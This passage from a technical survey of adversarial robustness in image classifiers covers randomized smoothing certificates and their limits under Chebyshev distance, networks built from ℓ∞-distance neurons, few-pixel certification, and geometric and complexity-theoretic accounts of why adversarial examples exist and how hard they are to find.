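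$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. For σ = 0.25, $p_A$ = 0.99 and $p_B$ = 0.01, the radius is 0.58.

The guarantee is in L2 because Gaussian noise has no preferred direction. A perturbation δ shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies, and how far the shifted cloud overlaps the old one depends only on the L2 length of δ. With two classes, the worst possible f has a flat boundary at right angles to the shift. In that case the probability of the original class falls from $p_A$ to

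$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right),$$

which reaches one half when $\|\delta\|_2 = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. Cohen and colleagues also prove that the radius cannot be improved without knowing more about f. For any longer perturbation, some classifier with the same two probabilities would make g change its answer.

Nobody can compute $p_A$ exactly for a neural network, so the certificate relies on sampling. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies of each image to guess the class and 100,000 more to estimate its probability, with at most a 0.1% chance of certifying too large a radius. This took 110 seconds per ImageNet image. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same answer, the largest radius the test can certify is about 3.8σ.

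### From an L2 radius to a Chebyshev bound

Dividing the certified L2 radius R by √d (about 55 for CIFAR-10 and 388 for ImageNet) gives a Chebyshev guarantee, because a cube of half-width R/√d just fits inside an L2 ball of radius R. The table applies this conversion to the radii at which Cohen and colleagues reported ImageNet results.

| L2 radius | Certified accuracy on ImageNet | Chebyshev bound on ImageNet | The same radius on CIFAR-10 |
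|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 0.33/255 | 2.3/255 |
| 1.0 | 37% | 0.66/255 | 4.6/255 |
| 2.0 | 19% | 1.3/255 | 9.2/255 |
| 3.0 | 12% | 2.0/255 | 13.8/255 |

An L2 radius that covers more than two grey levels on CIFAR-10 covers only a third of a grey level on ImageNet. Certifying the usual ImageNet bound of 4/255 this way requires an L2 radius of 6.09. Even if the classifier gave every noisy copy the same label, the noise would need a standard deviation σ of at least 1.6, which is more than the whole range from black to white.

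Other kinds of noise might have worked better for Chebyshev distance, and Cohen and colleagues expected that some would suit other norms. Two papers from 2020 found strict limits. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, consider noise drawn independently for each value from the same symmetric, continuous distribution with variance σ². Their argument uses a classifier that adds up all the pixel values and compares the total with a threshold. The noise typically changes the total by σ√d, because most of it cancels out. An attacker who adds ε to every value changes the total by εd. The attacker therefore needs an ε of only about σ/√d, whatever the shape of the noise. Their exact limit on the Chebyshev radius, for a top class with probability $p_1 \ge 1/2$ and a runner-up with probability $p_2$, is

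$$r_\infty \le \frac{\sigma}{2\sqrt{2}\,\sqrt{d}}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-p_1}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{p_2}}\right).$$

With probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, this is 7.1σ/√d. Gaussian noise achieves 2.3σ/√d, so no noise of this kind could certify a radius much more than three times as large. Uniform noise is worse, even though it fills a cube, the same shape as a Chebyshev ball. If each value moves by a random amount between −b and b, the certified Chebyshev radius must be below 2b/d. For CIFAR-10 this is less than a fifth of a grey level, even with b equal to the full pixel range.

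Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, prove a limit on smoothing that applies even when the noise is correlated across pixels. They require the guarantee to hold for every possible network f, at every input where the top class leads the runner-up by more than a fixed gap. The variance of the noise in 99% of the input values must then grow at least in proportion to ε²d, where ε is the Chebyshev bound and d is the number of input values. For the same bound, the minimum standard deviation is therefore seven times as large for ImageNet as for CIFAR-10. They conclude that smoothing can do little better than certifying a Euclidean bound with Gaussian noise and dividing it by √d.

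The theorem in "Random Smoothing Might Be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images" does not rule out the method, because its constant is small. For a gap of 0.5 and a Chebyshev bound of 4/255 on ImageNet, it requires noise with a root-mean-square size of only about 0.30, far less than the Gaussian method needs. More noise per pixel also need not lower accuracy. Cohen and colleagues observed that larger versions of a picture remain recognisable under stronger noise. Blum and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels per side to 48 and 64 and raised σ in proportion, from 0.12 to 0.18 and 0.24. The curves of certified accuracy against the Chebyshev bound stayed similar. Extra pixels that only repeat information can offset the extra noise, but the noise is still a problem for photographs whose class depends on fine detail that it would hide.

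Both limits also assume that the certificate uses only f's outputs under noise. Blum and colleagues suggested reducing the dimension of the images first, and later work has tried this. *Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness* (2023) smooths in a low-dimensional space that leaves out features with little statistical importance. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) also smooths in lower dimensions, but its guarantee is for L2.

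### Networks built from Chebyshev distances

Instead of looking for a better proof about ordinary networks, researchers can build networks for which the proof is easy. An ordinary neuron multiplies its inputs by weights and adds the results, so many small changes can add up to a large one. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certifying ℓ∞ Robustness using Neural Networks with ℓ∞-dist Neurons*, replace it with a neuron that computes the Chebyshev distance from its input z to a stored vector w:

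$$u(z) = \|z - w\|_\infty + b.$$

If no input value changes by more than ε, the triangle inequality guarantees that this distance changes by at most ε. The same is true of every neuron in the layer, so the next layer also receives values that have changed by at most ε. Repeating the argument for each layer shows that no final score can change by more than ε, however many layers or inputs the network has. The network therefore has a Lipschitz constant of 1 under Chebyshev distance.

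The certificate can be computed from the scores in one ordinary pass through the network. In the worst case, the winning score falls by ε and the runner-up rises by ε, so the lead shrinks by 2ε. The answer therefore cannot change while ε is less than half the lead. If the two scores differ by 0.08, the network is robust within 0.04, or about 10/255. This also gives the kind of global guarantee that Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen's verifier searches for, because every input with a lead of more than 2ε keeps its label, tested or not.

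These networks are hard to train because only the input value furthest from its stored counterpart affects a neuron's output, so most entries of the gradient are zero. Zhang and colleagues therefore began training with Lp distances at a small p, such as 8, and raised p gradually. *Boosting the Certified Robustness of L-infinity Distance Nets* found that using a small p undermines the robustness guarantee early in training. At p = 8, the scores of a six-layer network could change by up to 568 times the change in its input, so a large gap between the top score and the others was not evidence of robustness. Adapting the training objective to this problem raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 from 33.30% to 40.06%.

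### Few-pixel changes

Bound propagation usually works on convex sets, which contain the whole straight line between any two of their points. The L1, L2 and Chebyshev balls are convex, but the L0 ball is not. For example, if an attacker may change one pixel of the two-pixel black image (0, 0), then (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both allowed, but the point halfway between them, (0.5, 0.5), is not, because both of its pixels have changed. Putting a box around the L0 ball does not help, because the attacker can set any pixel to any value, so the box contains every image.

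*Tight Robustness Certification through the Convex Hull of ℓ0 Attacks* (Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen, 2025) derives the smallest convex set that contains the L0 ball. This set is the overlap between the box of all valid images and a stretched L1 ball. The verifier can easily find the lowest value of a linear function over it. It computes how far each pixel alone could lower the function's value, then subtracts the t largest reductions from the value at the original image, where t is the number of pixels the attacker may change.

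In one example, the aim is to prove that the network's final output cannot be negative. Pixels range from −1 to 1, the image is (−0.3, 0, 0.65) and t is 2. One neuron computes 2y₁ − 3y₂ + 7y₃, which is 3.95 for this image. Changing the first, second or third pixel alone could lower this value by at most 1.4, 3 or 11.55, respectively.

| Set used by the verifier | Lowest value of the neuron | Proof succeeds |
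|---|---|---|
| Box, all three pixels change | 3.95 − 1.4 − 3 − 11.55 = −12 | No |
| Stretched L1 ball alone | 3.95 − 2 × 11.55 = −19.15 | No |
| Smallest convex set | 3.95 − 3 − 11.55 = −10.6 | Yes |

In high dimensions, the stretched L1 ball has almost the same volume as the smallest convex set, but it gives much looser bounds. Its corners extend beyond the valid images, and a linear function takes its lowest value at a corner.

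The new bounds are rarely enough to prove robustness by themselves. One CIFAR-10 network was robust to every one-pixel change on 61 of the first 100 test images, but the bounds could not prove this for any of them. They are more useful inside a complete verifier called CoVerD. An MNIST image has about 16 billion sets of four pixels, too many to check separately. CoVerD covers them with larger groups of pixels, tries to prove robustness for each group, and splits any group for which the proof fails. Tighter bounds let it start with larger groups. On CoVerD's hardest benchmarks, where a single image can take hours on eight graphics processors, the tighter bounds made verification 1.24 to 7.07 times as fast, with a geometric mean of 3.16.

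### Certified accuracies and random seeds

The table lists some of the highest certified accuracies on CIFAR-10, along with earlier results for comparison.

| Metric and bound | Method | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Chebyshev, 2/255 | Gaussian smoothing, Blum and colleagues (2020) | 62.6% |
| Chebyshev, 8/255 | Interval training, Gowal and colleagues (2018) | 32.0% |
| Chebyshev, 8/255 | Distance neurons with ordinary final layers, Zhang and colleagues (2021) | 35.1% |
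| Chebyshev, 8/255 | Distance neurons only, *Boosting* (2021) | 40.1% |
| L2, 36/255 | SLL, a Lipschitz network (2023) | 64.8% |
| L2, 108/255 | AOL, a Lipschitz network (2022) | 49.0% |

An L2 bound of 36/255 is a length of 0.14, which guarantees robustness to Chebyshev changes of only about two thirds of a grey level, far less than a Chebyshev bound of 8/255 does, despite the larger number. The largest L2 bound, 108/255, is 0.42, below the usual 0.5. *LipNeXt* (2026), which scales networks with a limited L2 Lipschitz constant to a billion parameters, reports better results than both of these networks at every bound except 108/255, where AOL remains ahead. On ImageNet, *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) reports that only methods using diffusion models, a type of image generator, certify more images than its own method, and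 that they take 9 to 12 times as long.

At a bound of 8/255, the certified accuracy of 40.1% is far below the leading RobustBench network's 75.28% accuracy under attack. These figures come from different networks, so the gap doesn't measure how many adversarial examples the attacks miss. Networks with the best scores under attack are usually too large and irregular for a verifier to handle. As recently as 2026, *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* used a seven-layer convolutional network for certified training.

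Small differences between certified accuracies may also be due to chance. Le and Cao trained ten MNIST networks that differed only in the random seed, which determines the starting weights and other random choices in training. They ran a leading verifier on 100 test images for each network, with a limit of five minutes per proof. Ordinary accuracy was almost identical, with a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points. But at a Chebyshev bound of 0.007, certified accuracy averaged 54.3%, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points. For detecting frost in photographs of the surface of Mars, the standard deviation reached 11.8 points. Le and Cao compare this with 11 papers on certified robustness, whose largest reported improvements ranged from 2.04 to 9.85 points, without confidence intervals.

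The comparison is less damaging than it looks, partly because Le and Cao trained their networks in the ordinary way, whereas most of those papers trained networks specifically for certification. Le and Cao also measured the spread where certified accuracy was falling fastest. Average certified accuracy on MNIST dropped from 81.6% at a bound of 0.006 to 22.3% at 0.008. A network whose certified distances were all about 15% longer than average would therefore score around 80% at 0.007 instead of 54%. Comparing whole curves of certified accuracy against the bound would show much less variation.

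Picking the best seed works only if its advantage carries over to other images. Le and Cao split the 100 images in half and compared the networks' scores on the two halves. For MNIST the correlation was at least 0.966, so some seeds had produced more robust networks. For the Mars photographs it fell as low as 0.311. At most of the bounds, those networks differed by only about six points, a difference that is hard to distinguish from chance with 50 images in each half.

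## Why nearly every imperfect classifier has errors close by

An ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network usually has an error within a few grey levels of every test image. This may be a serious defect, but in a space with thousands of dimensions, even a classifier with a perfectly flat boundary and a low error rate can have an error close to nearly every input.

### From an error rate in noise to a distance

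Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, start with a linear classifier. Suppose it labels a CIFAR-10 image correctly with margin m. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ = 0.1 to each of the 3,072 values, and suppose that the classifier errs on 1% of the noisy copies, whose true label stays the same. The distance to the boundary follows:

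1. Noise z changes the score by $w \cdot z$. This is a sum of independent Gaussian terms, so it is Gaussian too, with standard deviation $\sigma\|w\|_2$.
2. The classifier errs when the score falls by more than m, which has probability $\Phi(-m/(\sigma\|w\|_2))$. For this to equal 0.01, $m/(\sigma\|w\|_2)$ must be 2.33.
3. The L2 distance to a flat boundary is $m/\|w\|_2$, which is therefore 2.33σ, or 0.23.
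4. The noise has an L2 length of about σ√d = 0.1 × 55.4 = 5.54.

The nearest error is 24 times closer to the original input than a typical noisy copy is, although the classifier gets 99% of those copies right. For an error rate of μ under noise with standard deviation σ, the distance to the nearest error is $-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$, which does not depend on the number of input values, d. With only three input values instead of 3,072, the boundary would still be 0.23 away, but the noise would have a length of about 0.17. Only the part of the noise perpendicular to the boundary matters, and that part is small because random noise spreads its length over all 3,072 directions. An attacker can put the whole change into the perpendicular direction.

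The Chebyshev distance to the boundary is $m/\|w\|_1$. Suppose the weights are random Gaussian numbers with mean zero and standard deviation $s$. Their average absolute value is $0.80s$, so $\|w\|_1$ is about $0.80sd$, while $\|w\|_2$ is about $s\sqrt{d}$. The Chebyshev distance is therefore the Euclidean distance, 0.233, divided by $0.80\sqrt{d}$, which gives 0.233 / (0.80 × 55.4) = 0.0053, or 1.3 grey levels. The random noise that caused errors only 1% of the time had a standard deviation of 25.5 grey levels.

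Reducing the error rate moves the boundary away slowly:

| Error rate in noise (σ = 0.1) | L2 distance | Chebyshev distance, Gaussian weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.23 | 1.3 grey levels |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.31 | 1.8 |
| 1 in a million | 0.48 | 2.7 |
| 1 in a billion | 0.60 | 3.5 |

To put the boundary 8 grey levels away, this classifier would need an error rate of about one in 10⁴³.

### Neural networks in noise

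Neural networks do not have flat boundaries, so Ford and colleagues tested how well the formula fits them. For each test image, they found the noise level at which a network misclassified 1% of noisy copies, and compared it with the L2 distance to the nearest error that projected gradient descent could find. Most CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images lay close to the formula's prediction. An adversarially trained network deviated most, with errors further away than predicted.

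The fit can be poor for a single image. An ImageNet network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda photograph "miniature poodle". If the boundary were flat, the nearest such error would be at a distance of 0.246, and a targeted attack found one at 0.189. But an attack that accepted any wrong label found an image labelled "indri" (a lemur) at 0.024.

One version of the argument does not assume a flat boundary. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, for any classifier that errs on a share μ < 1/2 of the noisy copies, at least half of those copies lie within L2 distance $-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ of an error. With a flat boundary, the median distance from a noisy copy to an error equals this limit, and no other shape can make it larger. The limit applies only to the noisy copies, so the original image could be further from an error. Ford and colleagues found that their networks were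 already close to the limit, so errors could be much further from noisy images only if the networks made fewer errors in noise.

The inequality gives a much weaker bound for Chebyshev distance. Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under $\ell_p$-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, extended it to every norm from L2 to L∞. With the same noise and a 1% error rate, the limit is again 0.23, which is 59 grey levels as a Chebyshev distance. A classifier that relies on only one input value reaches this limit. The 1.3 grey levels in the example therefore result from spreading the weights over many pixels as well as from the error rate.

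Robustness under Chebyshev distance can improve while accuracy in noise gets worse. The MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues trained against Chebyshev attacks was 78.2% accurate in noise with σ = 0.3, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network. The attack-trained network appears to have learned to push each pixel towards black or white, which cancels small changes to every pixel but not occasional large ones.

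### Two concentric spheres

The noise argument starts from a single image, whereas *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) studies a whole dataset that is simple enough to analyse exactly. Each input has 500 coordinates and lies on one of two concentric spheres, with radii 1 and 1.3, and the classifier must tell which. Moving along a sphere never changes the true label, so every error found there is a real one.

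A network with two hidden layers, trained on 50 million points, made no errors on 20 million new ones. Projected gradient descent along the inner sphere still found errors at an average L2 distance of 0.18 from random starting points. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

Their theorem covers any classifier whose accuracy p on the inner sphere is at least 50% but below 100%. In n dimensions, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most

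$$O\!\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt{n}}\right),$$

which for a fixed accuracy shrinks like 1/√n. The proof uses an older geometric result that, of all error regions with the same area, a cap cut off by a flat plane stays furthest from the other points on average. What remains is to locate the edge of the cap. One coordinate of a random point on the sphere is approximately Gaussian with standard deviation 1/√n, so a cap with 1% of the area begins about 2.33/√n above the equator. In 500 dimensions that is only 0.10. In three dimensions the same cap would begin at 0.98, almost at the pole. Nearly all of a high-dimensional sphere lies close to its equator, and hence close to the cap.

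At an error rate of one in ten million, the same approximation gives a distance limit of 0.23. The network's average of 0.18 was somewhat below the limit for its apparent error rate. But across 60 networks with three architectures, Gilmer and colleagues found distances close to the limit whenever they could measure the error rate.

A perfect classifier exists for this dataset, so the theorem does not make errors inevitable. A network that adds up weighted squares of the coordinates learned a perfect solution from unlimited training data. When trained on only a million points, it gave most of the 500 directions a wrong weight but still made no mistakes on 20 million random points, so ordinary testing could not distinguish it from the perfect version.

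### Classes spread through the pixel cube

Shafahi and colleagues proved a result that covers even classifiers that make no errors on unchanged inputs. Their condition is that each class must be spread widely enough through the cube $[0,1]^d$ of possible images. Let U be the highest probability density of a class, where a class spread evenly over the whole cube has a density of 1. Suppose the classifier gives that class's label to a fraction f of the cube, at most one half. Then for L2, Chebyshev and every norm in between, the share of the class's images that the classifier gets wrong, either immediately or after a change of at most ε, is at least

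$$1 - U\left[1 - \Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(1-f) + \sqrt{2\pi}\,\epsilon\right)\right].$$

The argument resembles the one for the sphere. Inputs with other labels fill at least half the cube. An isoperimetric inequality gives the minimum volume of that region after it is expanded by ε in every direction. Only inputs outside the expanded region are safe, and the share of the class that lies there is at most U times the remaining volume.

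Take a class spread evenly over half of the cube, so that U = 2, and a classifier that labels exactly that half correctly. At the usual CIFAR-10 bounds, the theorem and its L1 version give these minimum shares of vulnerable images:

| Bound | Images with an adversarial example |
|---|---|
| L2, 0.5 | 79% |
| L1, 12 | 41% |
| Chebyshev, 8/255 | 6.3% |

The Chebyshev result cannot be improved. For a classifier that only checks whether one particular value is above 0.5, exactly 6.3% of the class lies within 8/255 of the boundary. The formula treats ε the same way under L2 and Chebyshev distance, but the distances have very different ranges. A Chebyshev distance of 1 can turn black into white, but an L2 distance of 1 is short because opposite corners of the cube are 55 apart.

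The theorem's guarantee is slightly stronger when there are many classes. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, a classifier assigns at least one label to no more than a thousandth of the cube. If that class's images are spread evenly over a region of exactly that size, the theorem guarantees that about 12% of them are vulnerable at a Chebyshev bound of 4/255, but the guarantee disappears if the peak density is 14% higher.

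### Whether photographs meet the conditions

Nearly all images in the cube look like static, so no class of photographs is spread over half of it. The theorem quickly weakens when a class is concentrated in a small part of the cube, even under L2. Suppose a CIFAR-10 class evenly fills a smaller cube whose sides are half the pixel range. Its density is 2³⁰⁷², and if the classifier gives its label to half of the full cube, the theorem guarantees nothing until ε reaches 26, which is enough to change every value in the image by 120 grey levels.

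Shafahi and colleagues recognise this limitation. If images lie on a thin surface inside the cube, the density is infinite, so they suggest thickening the surface with slight random noise before applying the theorem. This makes the density finite but can leave it enormous. They also compared CIFAR-10 with MNIST digits enlarged to 56 by 56 pixels, which have about as many values per image as CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 networks were much easier to attack, with or without adversarial training. They attribute this to CIFAR-10 classes being more varied and therefore less concentrated.

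Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that attacks became easier at higher resolutions. They also measured the volume that each class of photographs occupied, which shrank exponentially as the resolution rose. This shrinkage weakens the theorem's guarantee, so something else must explain why the attacks became easier.

Another reason for doubt is that the theorems apply to any classifier, human or artificial, yet people resist most of the perturbations that fool networks. Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, infer that natural images must be concentrated in small volumes. Like Yang and colleagues, they prove that well-separated classes allow a robust classifier. They also prove that, conversely, an accurate robust classifier requires at least one class to occupy an exponentially small volume. This converse is weaker than it sounds, because they assume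 that all images lie at least ε from the edge of the space, which in high dimensions already confines them to an exponentially small part of it.

*Empirically Measuring Concentration* (Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) also directly measured how far real data forces errors to spread. The researchers looked for a region that contains a given share of the images and has as few other images as possible within ε of it. A classifier that erred only inside that region would be about as robust as its error rate allows. On CIFAR-10, they found a region that contained 14.2% of the test images, and 29.2% were either inside it or within a Chebyshev distance of 8/255. For comparison, an adversarially trained network had an ordinary error rate of 12.7% and an error rate of 53.0% under attack.

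Prescott and colleagues found much better regions by cutting the data with flat planes. They chose planes whose normal vector $w$ has a small $\|w\|_1$ and points in a direction along which the images vary a lot, which keeps the boundary far from most images in Chebyshev distance. One region contained 5.2% of CIFAR-10 images and grew to only 6.3% when expanded by 8/255. Attacks at the same bound raise the current RobustBench leader's error rate by about 18 percentage points. The distribution of the images therefore accounts for at most about one point of such an increase.

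No one could train a classifier that errs only in the flat region, because it would have to label everything outside that region correctly. Its errors also don't have to resemble real mistakes. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) argues that such limits on robustness should take the labels into account as well as the images.

The direction of a boundary can affect the distance to the nearest error more than the error rate does. Gilmer and colleagues compared two flat cuts through MNIST. The first was perpendicular to the direction in which the digits vary most. It cut off 1% of the images, and the average L2 distance to it was about 6.6. The second was perpendicular to a direction in which the digits hardly vary. It cut off only 0.01% of the images, but the average distance was 0.084. Their ordinary convolutional network had an error rate of 0.7% and an average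 distance of 1.3, so a network with a similar error rate on MNIST could have errors about five times further away.

Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, studied errors on an artificial visual task with a known true boundary. Ordinary test errors clustered near that boundary, where people would also find the images difficult, while adversarial examples appeared almost everywhere and were often obvious mistakes. Restricting the attack to images that the task could produce cut adversarial errors by 90%, and those that remained were mostly difficult cases. On the concentric spheres, by contrast, the attack found many errors even when restricted to the data. These measurements fit Zhao's judgment that the sphere results probably do not explain practical adversarial examples by themselves.

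### The size of a network's class regions

If the distribution of photographs does not force errors to be close, the way networks label everything else might. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, studied the set of all inputs to which a network assigns a class with more than 90% confidence. To sample this set, they started from random static and followed the gradient until the confidence passed 90%. They then estimated the dimension of the samples in two ways. The participation ratio is

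$$\frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2},$$

where the λ are the variances along the principal directions. It equals 1 if all the variation is in one direction, and 3,072 if it is spread equally over all the directions of CIFAR-10. The nearest-neighbour estimate compares each sample's distances to its two closest neighbours.

| CIFAR-10 | Participation ratio | Nearest-neighbour estimate |
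|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network's class regions | about 3,060 | at least 500 |
| Real images of one class | about 10 | about 20 |

On ImageNet, the participation ratio was over 130,000 of a possible 150,528 for an ordinary ResNet-50, and about 20 for real images.

Salvatore and colleagues argue that a region extending in so many directions must come close to any image, including images of other classes. In their simplified model, the region is a d-dimensional ellipsoid in D-dimensional space, and each missing dimension adds 1/6 to the expected squared distance from a random point. For CIFAR-10, the squared distance falls from about 500 for a low-dimensional ellipsoid to about 50 for a full-dimensional one. The distance itself falls from about 22 to about 7, which is still 14 times the usual L2 bound, so high dimension alone does not bring the ellipsoid close enough to explain adversarial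 examples.

They tested the account on 18 CIFAR-10 networks with different levels of Chebyshev robustness. More robust networks had lower-dimensional regions, and random static was further from those regions. The most robust network's regions still had a participation ratio of about 250, well above the 10 for real images. Most samples looked like noise, but a few from the lowest-dimensional regions of the robust networks were recognisable. One network produced a horse, a dog and a deer from regions with participation ratios of 140, 133 and 80.

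Part of this correlation may come from the method. Random static varies in every direction, so if the search has to change it only slightly, the samples keep a high participation ratio. The 90% threshold is also stricter for robust networks, whose typical confidence on correctly classified photographs is only 60% to 70%. Both problems make it harder to tell whether lower dimension causes robustness or just accompanies it, though neither explains why some samples from robust networks look like animals.

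Still, training can change the regions a network assigns to each class, whereas the earlier theorems depend on the number of pixels and the distribution of photographs, which are fixed. None of the 18 networks had been trained specifically to reduce the dimension of those regions.

### What a short distance shows

The flat-boundary formula helps interpret a short distance to an error. Suppose an attack finds an error at L2 distance 0.2. If the network misclassifies 1% of noisy copies with σ = 0.1, a flat boundary would be 0.23 away, so the attack adds little to what was known from the noise. If it misclassifies only one copy in a billion, a flat boundary would be 0.60 away. The real boundary must then be unusually close in a direction that random noise rarely takes, which is a weakness of that particular network.

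The first network still has a problem, because the errors in noise come from the network, and geometry only converts their rate into a distance. These errors are hard to remove. When Ford and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on images with noise of σ = 0.15, it classified 99.9% of noisy training images correctly but only 77.5% of noisy test images.

The Chebyshev distance to the nearest error also depends on how the network combines its inputs. For a linear classifier with a 1% error rate at σ = 0.1, the boundary is between 1.1 grey levels away, if all the weights are the same size, and 59, if only one input value affects the output. Recognising an animal in a photograph requires evidence from many pixels, so a useful network cannot get close to 59. We don't know how far above 1.1 the distance could rise without the network losing accuracy.

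## Why a close adversarial example may still be hard to find

A network can make an error on an input very close to an image even when an attacker has no practical way to find that input. Similarly, a combination lock always has a combination of only a few digits that opens it, but the lock still works if a thief would need years to find them.

### Existence and search

Whether an adversarial example exists within ε does not depend on the attacker, but a claim that the network is easy to attack does. It involves a procedure A, which takes an image x and returns a changed one. The procedure succeeds with probability at least p if

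$$\Pr\left[\,D(x, A(x)) \le \epsilon \ \text{ and } \ C(A(x)) \neq y\,\right] \ge p,$$

where the probability covers the choice of image and any random choices the procedure makes. The claim also has to state what the procedure needs:

- Knowledge: the attacker may have white-box access, black-box access or no access at all.
- Computation: some attacks take one gradient calculation per image and others take tens of thousands.
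- Queries: an attacker without the weights may have to send inputs to the real system, which can charge for them, limit them or notice them.
- Control over the input: some attacks work only if the attacker can set every pixel value exactly.

### Searching at random

The simplest way to search for an adversarial example is to add random noise to an image and see whether the label changes, which requires no knowledge of the network. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023) tested this in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*. For each of the 45 pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, they trained a convolutional network to tell the two classes apart and ran a gradient-based attack on the images. For each image on which the attack succeeded, they tried 2,000 random perturbations at one, two, five and ten times the L2 length of the attack's perturbation. Even at ten times the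 length, random perturbations mostly failed to change the label, although in one example the noise made an aeroplane hard for people to recognise.

If a flat boundary is at L2 distance r, random noise only slightly longer than r is very unlikely to cross it. Only the part of the noise at right angles to the boundary matters, and with 3,072 input values that part is typically about 1/55 of the total length.

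| Length of the random perturbation | Chance of crossing the boundary |
|---|---|
| 2r | 1 in 5 × 10¹⁹³ |
| 5r | 1 in 5 × 10²⁸ |
| 10r | 1 in 70 million |
| 20r | 1 in 360 |

A tester who tried 2,000 perturbations of length 10r would almost certainly find no adversarial example, but an attacker who knew the right direction would need only one perturbation, slightly longer than r.

Sutton and colleagues prove a similar result for two classes of points that fill overlapping balls of radius 1, with a flat boundary halfway between their centres. Let each centre be a distance s from the boundary. If the points are spread evenly through the balls, a random perturbation of length up to δ leads to an error with probability at most

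$$\left(1 - \left(\frac{s}{1+\delta}\right)^2\right)^{d/2}.$$

If s = 0.05 and d = 150,528, the number of values in an ImageNet photograph, at least 99.97% of points can be misclassified after a change of length 0.06. Random perturbations of length up to 2.5, about 40 times as long, cause misclassification less than once in four million tries.

The formula keeps the L2 length fixed as d grows. If noise instead changes every pixel by a fixed amount, its L2 length grows with the size of the image, so its chance of causing an error need not vanish. Sutton and colleagues point out that this matters for Chebyshev bounds. They also found noise to be a weak remedy, because when they added large random perturbations during training, accuracy fell sharply and the networks remained about as vulnerable to attacks.

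### How hard the search can be

An attacker who has the network's weights can do much better than guessing, but no known method is fast for every network. *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes verifying a ReLU network as NP-complete, a result from their earlier work. A proposed solution to an NP-complete problem can be checked quickly, but a fast method for finding solutions would also solve thousands of other problems quickly, and no fast method is known for any of them.

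The difficulty arises because ReLU networks can represent logical formulas. In the problem 3SAT, the aim is to choose true or false for each variable so that every clause in a list, such as "a or b or not c", is true. With 1 for true and 0 for false, a network can compute this clause as

$$1 - \mathrm{ReLU}\big(1 - a - b - (1 - c)\big),$$

which is 1 if the clause is true and 0 if it is false. Inputs such as 0.5 would be neither true nor false, so the network also computes

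$$\mathrm{ReLU}(\eta - a) + \mathrm{ReLU}(a + \eta - 1)$$

for some small η. For inputs between 0 and 1, this equals η only if a is exactly 0 or 1. The permitted inputs form a Chebyshev ball of radius 0.5 around a uniform mid-grey image. Finding a point in that ball that gives every clause a score of 1, and every variable a value of 0 or 1, means solving the formula.

Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, use building blocks like these to repair two flaws in the original proof, which mishandled inputs close to 0 or 1 and did not show that a solution can always be written in a reasonable number of digits. They also prove that the problem stays NP-complete for networks with a single hidden layer. Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, prove that it is NP-complete to decide whether a ReLU classifier has an adversarial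 example within a given Chebyshev distance of an input, or within any other Lp distance with p above zero.

The difficulty of the search depends more on the number of ReLU units than on the number of pixels. Each unit either passes its input on or outputs zero. If we fix which of these each unit does, the network becomes linear and linear programming can search the ball quickly. With n units, there are up to 2ⁿ combinations to try. Sälzer and Lange show that if the number of ReLU units stays below a fixed limit, the search takes polynomial time, however many inputs the network has.

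### Attack against defence

Marro and Lombardi argue that the defender has the harder problem, because an attacker has to find only one bad input in the ball, while a defender has to find weights for which every input in the ball is good, without making the network useless. They prove that the defender's problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, even for a single training image. Researchers widely believe that even a machine that solved NP-complete problems instantly could not solve Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems efficiently. Marro and Lombardi suggest that this difference in difficulty is one reason why attacks keep breaking new defences.

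The advantage can shift to the defender if the defence acts after training. Counter-Attack, a proposed system, runs its own attack on every input it receives to check whether another label occurs within ε. If an attacker moves x to a differently labelled x′ within ε, then x is also within ε of x′, so an exact search around x′ finds another label. To pass the check, the attacker has to move x further than ε, and finding a differently labelled input that passes is Σ₂ᵖ-hard. The defender has to solve an NP-hard problem for every input. A faster, inexact search gives only part of the guarantee.

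### Why the hardest cases say little about ordinary networks

These results concern the worst case. Marro and Lombardi prove them by choosing networks that encode difficult formulas, and they do not consider whether training would produce such networks. They note that results about average difficulty are hard to obtain outside special cases. An attacker does not need a method that works on every network, or even on every image.

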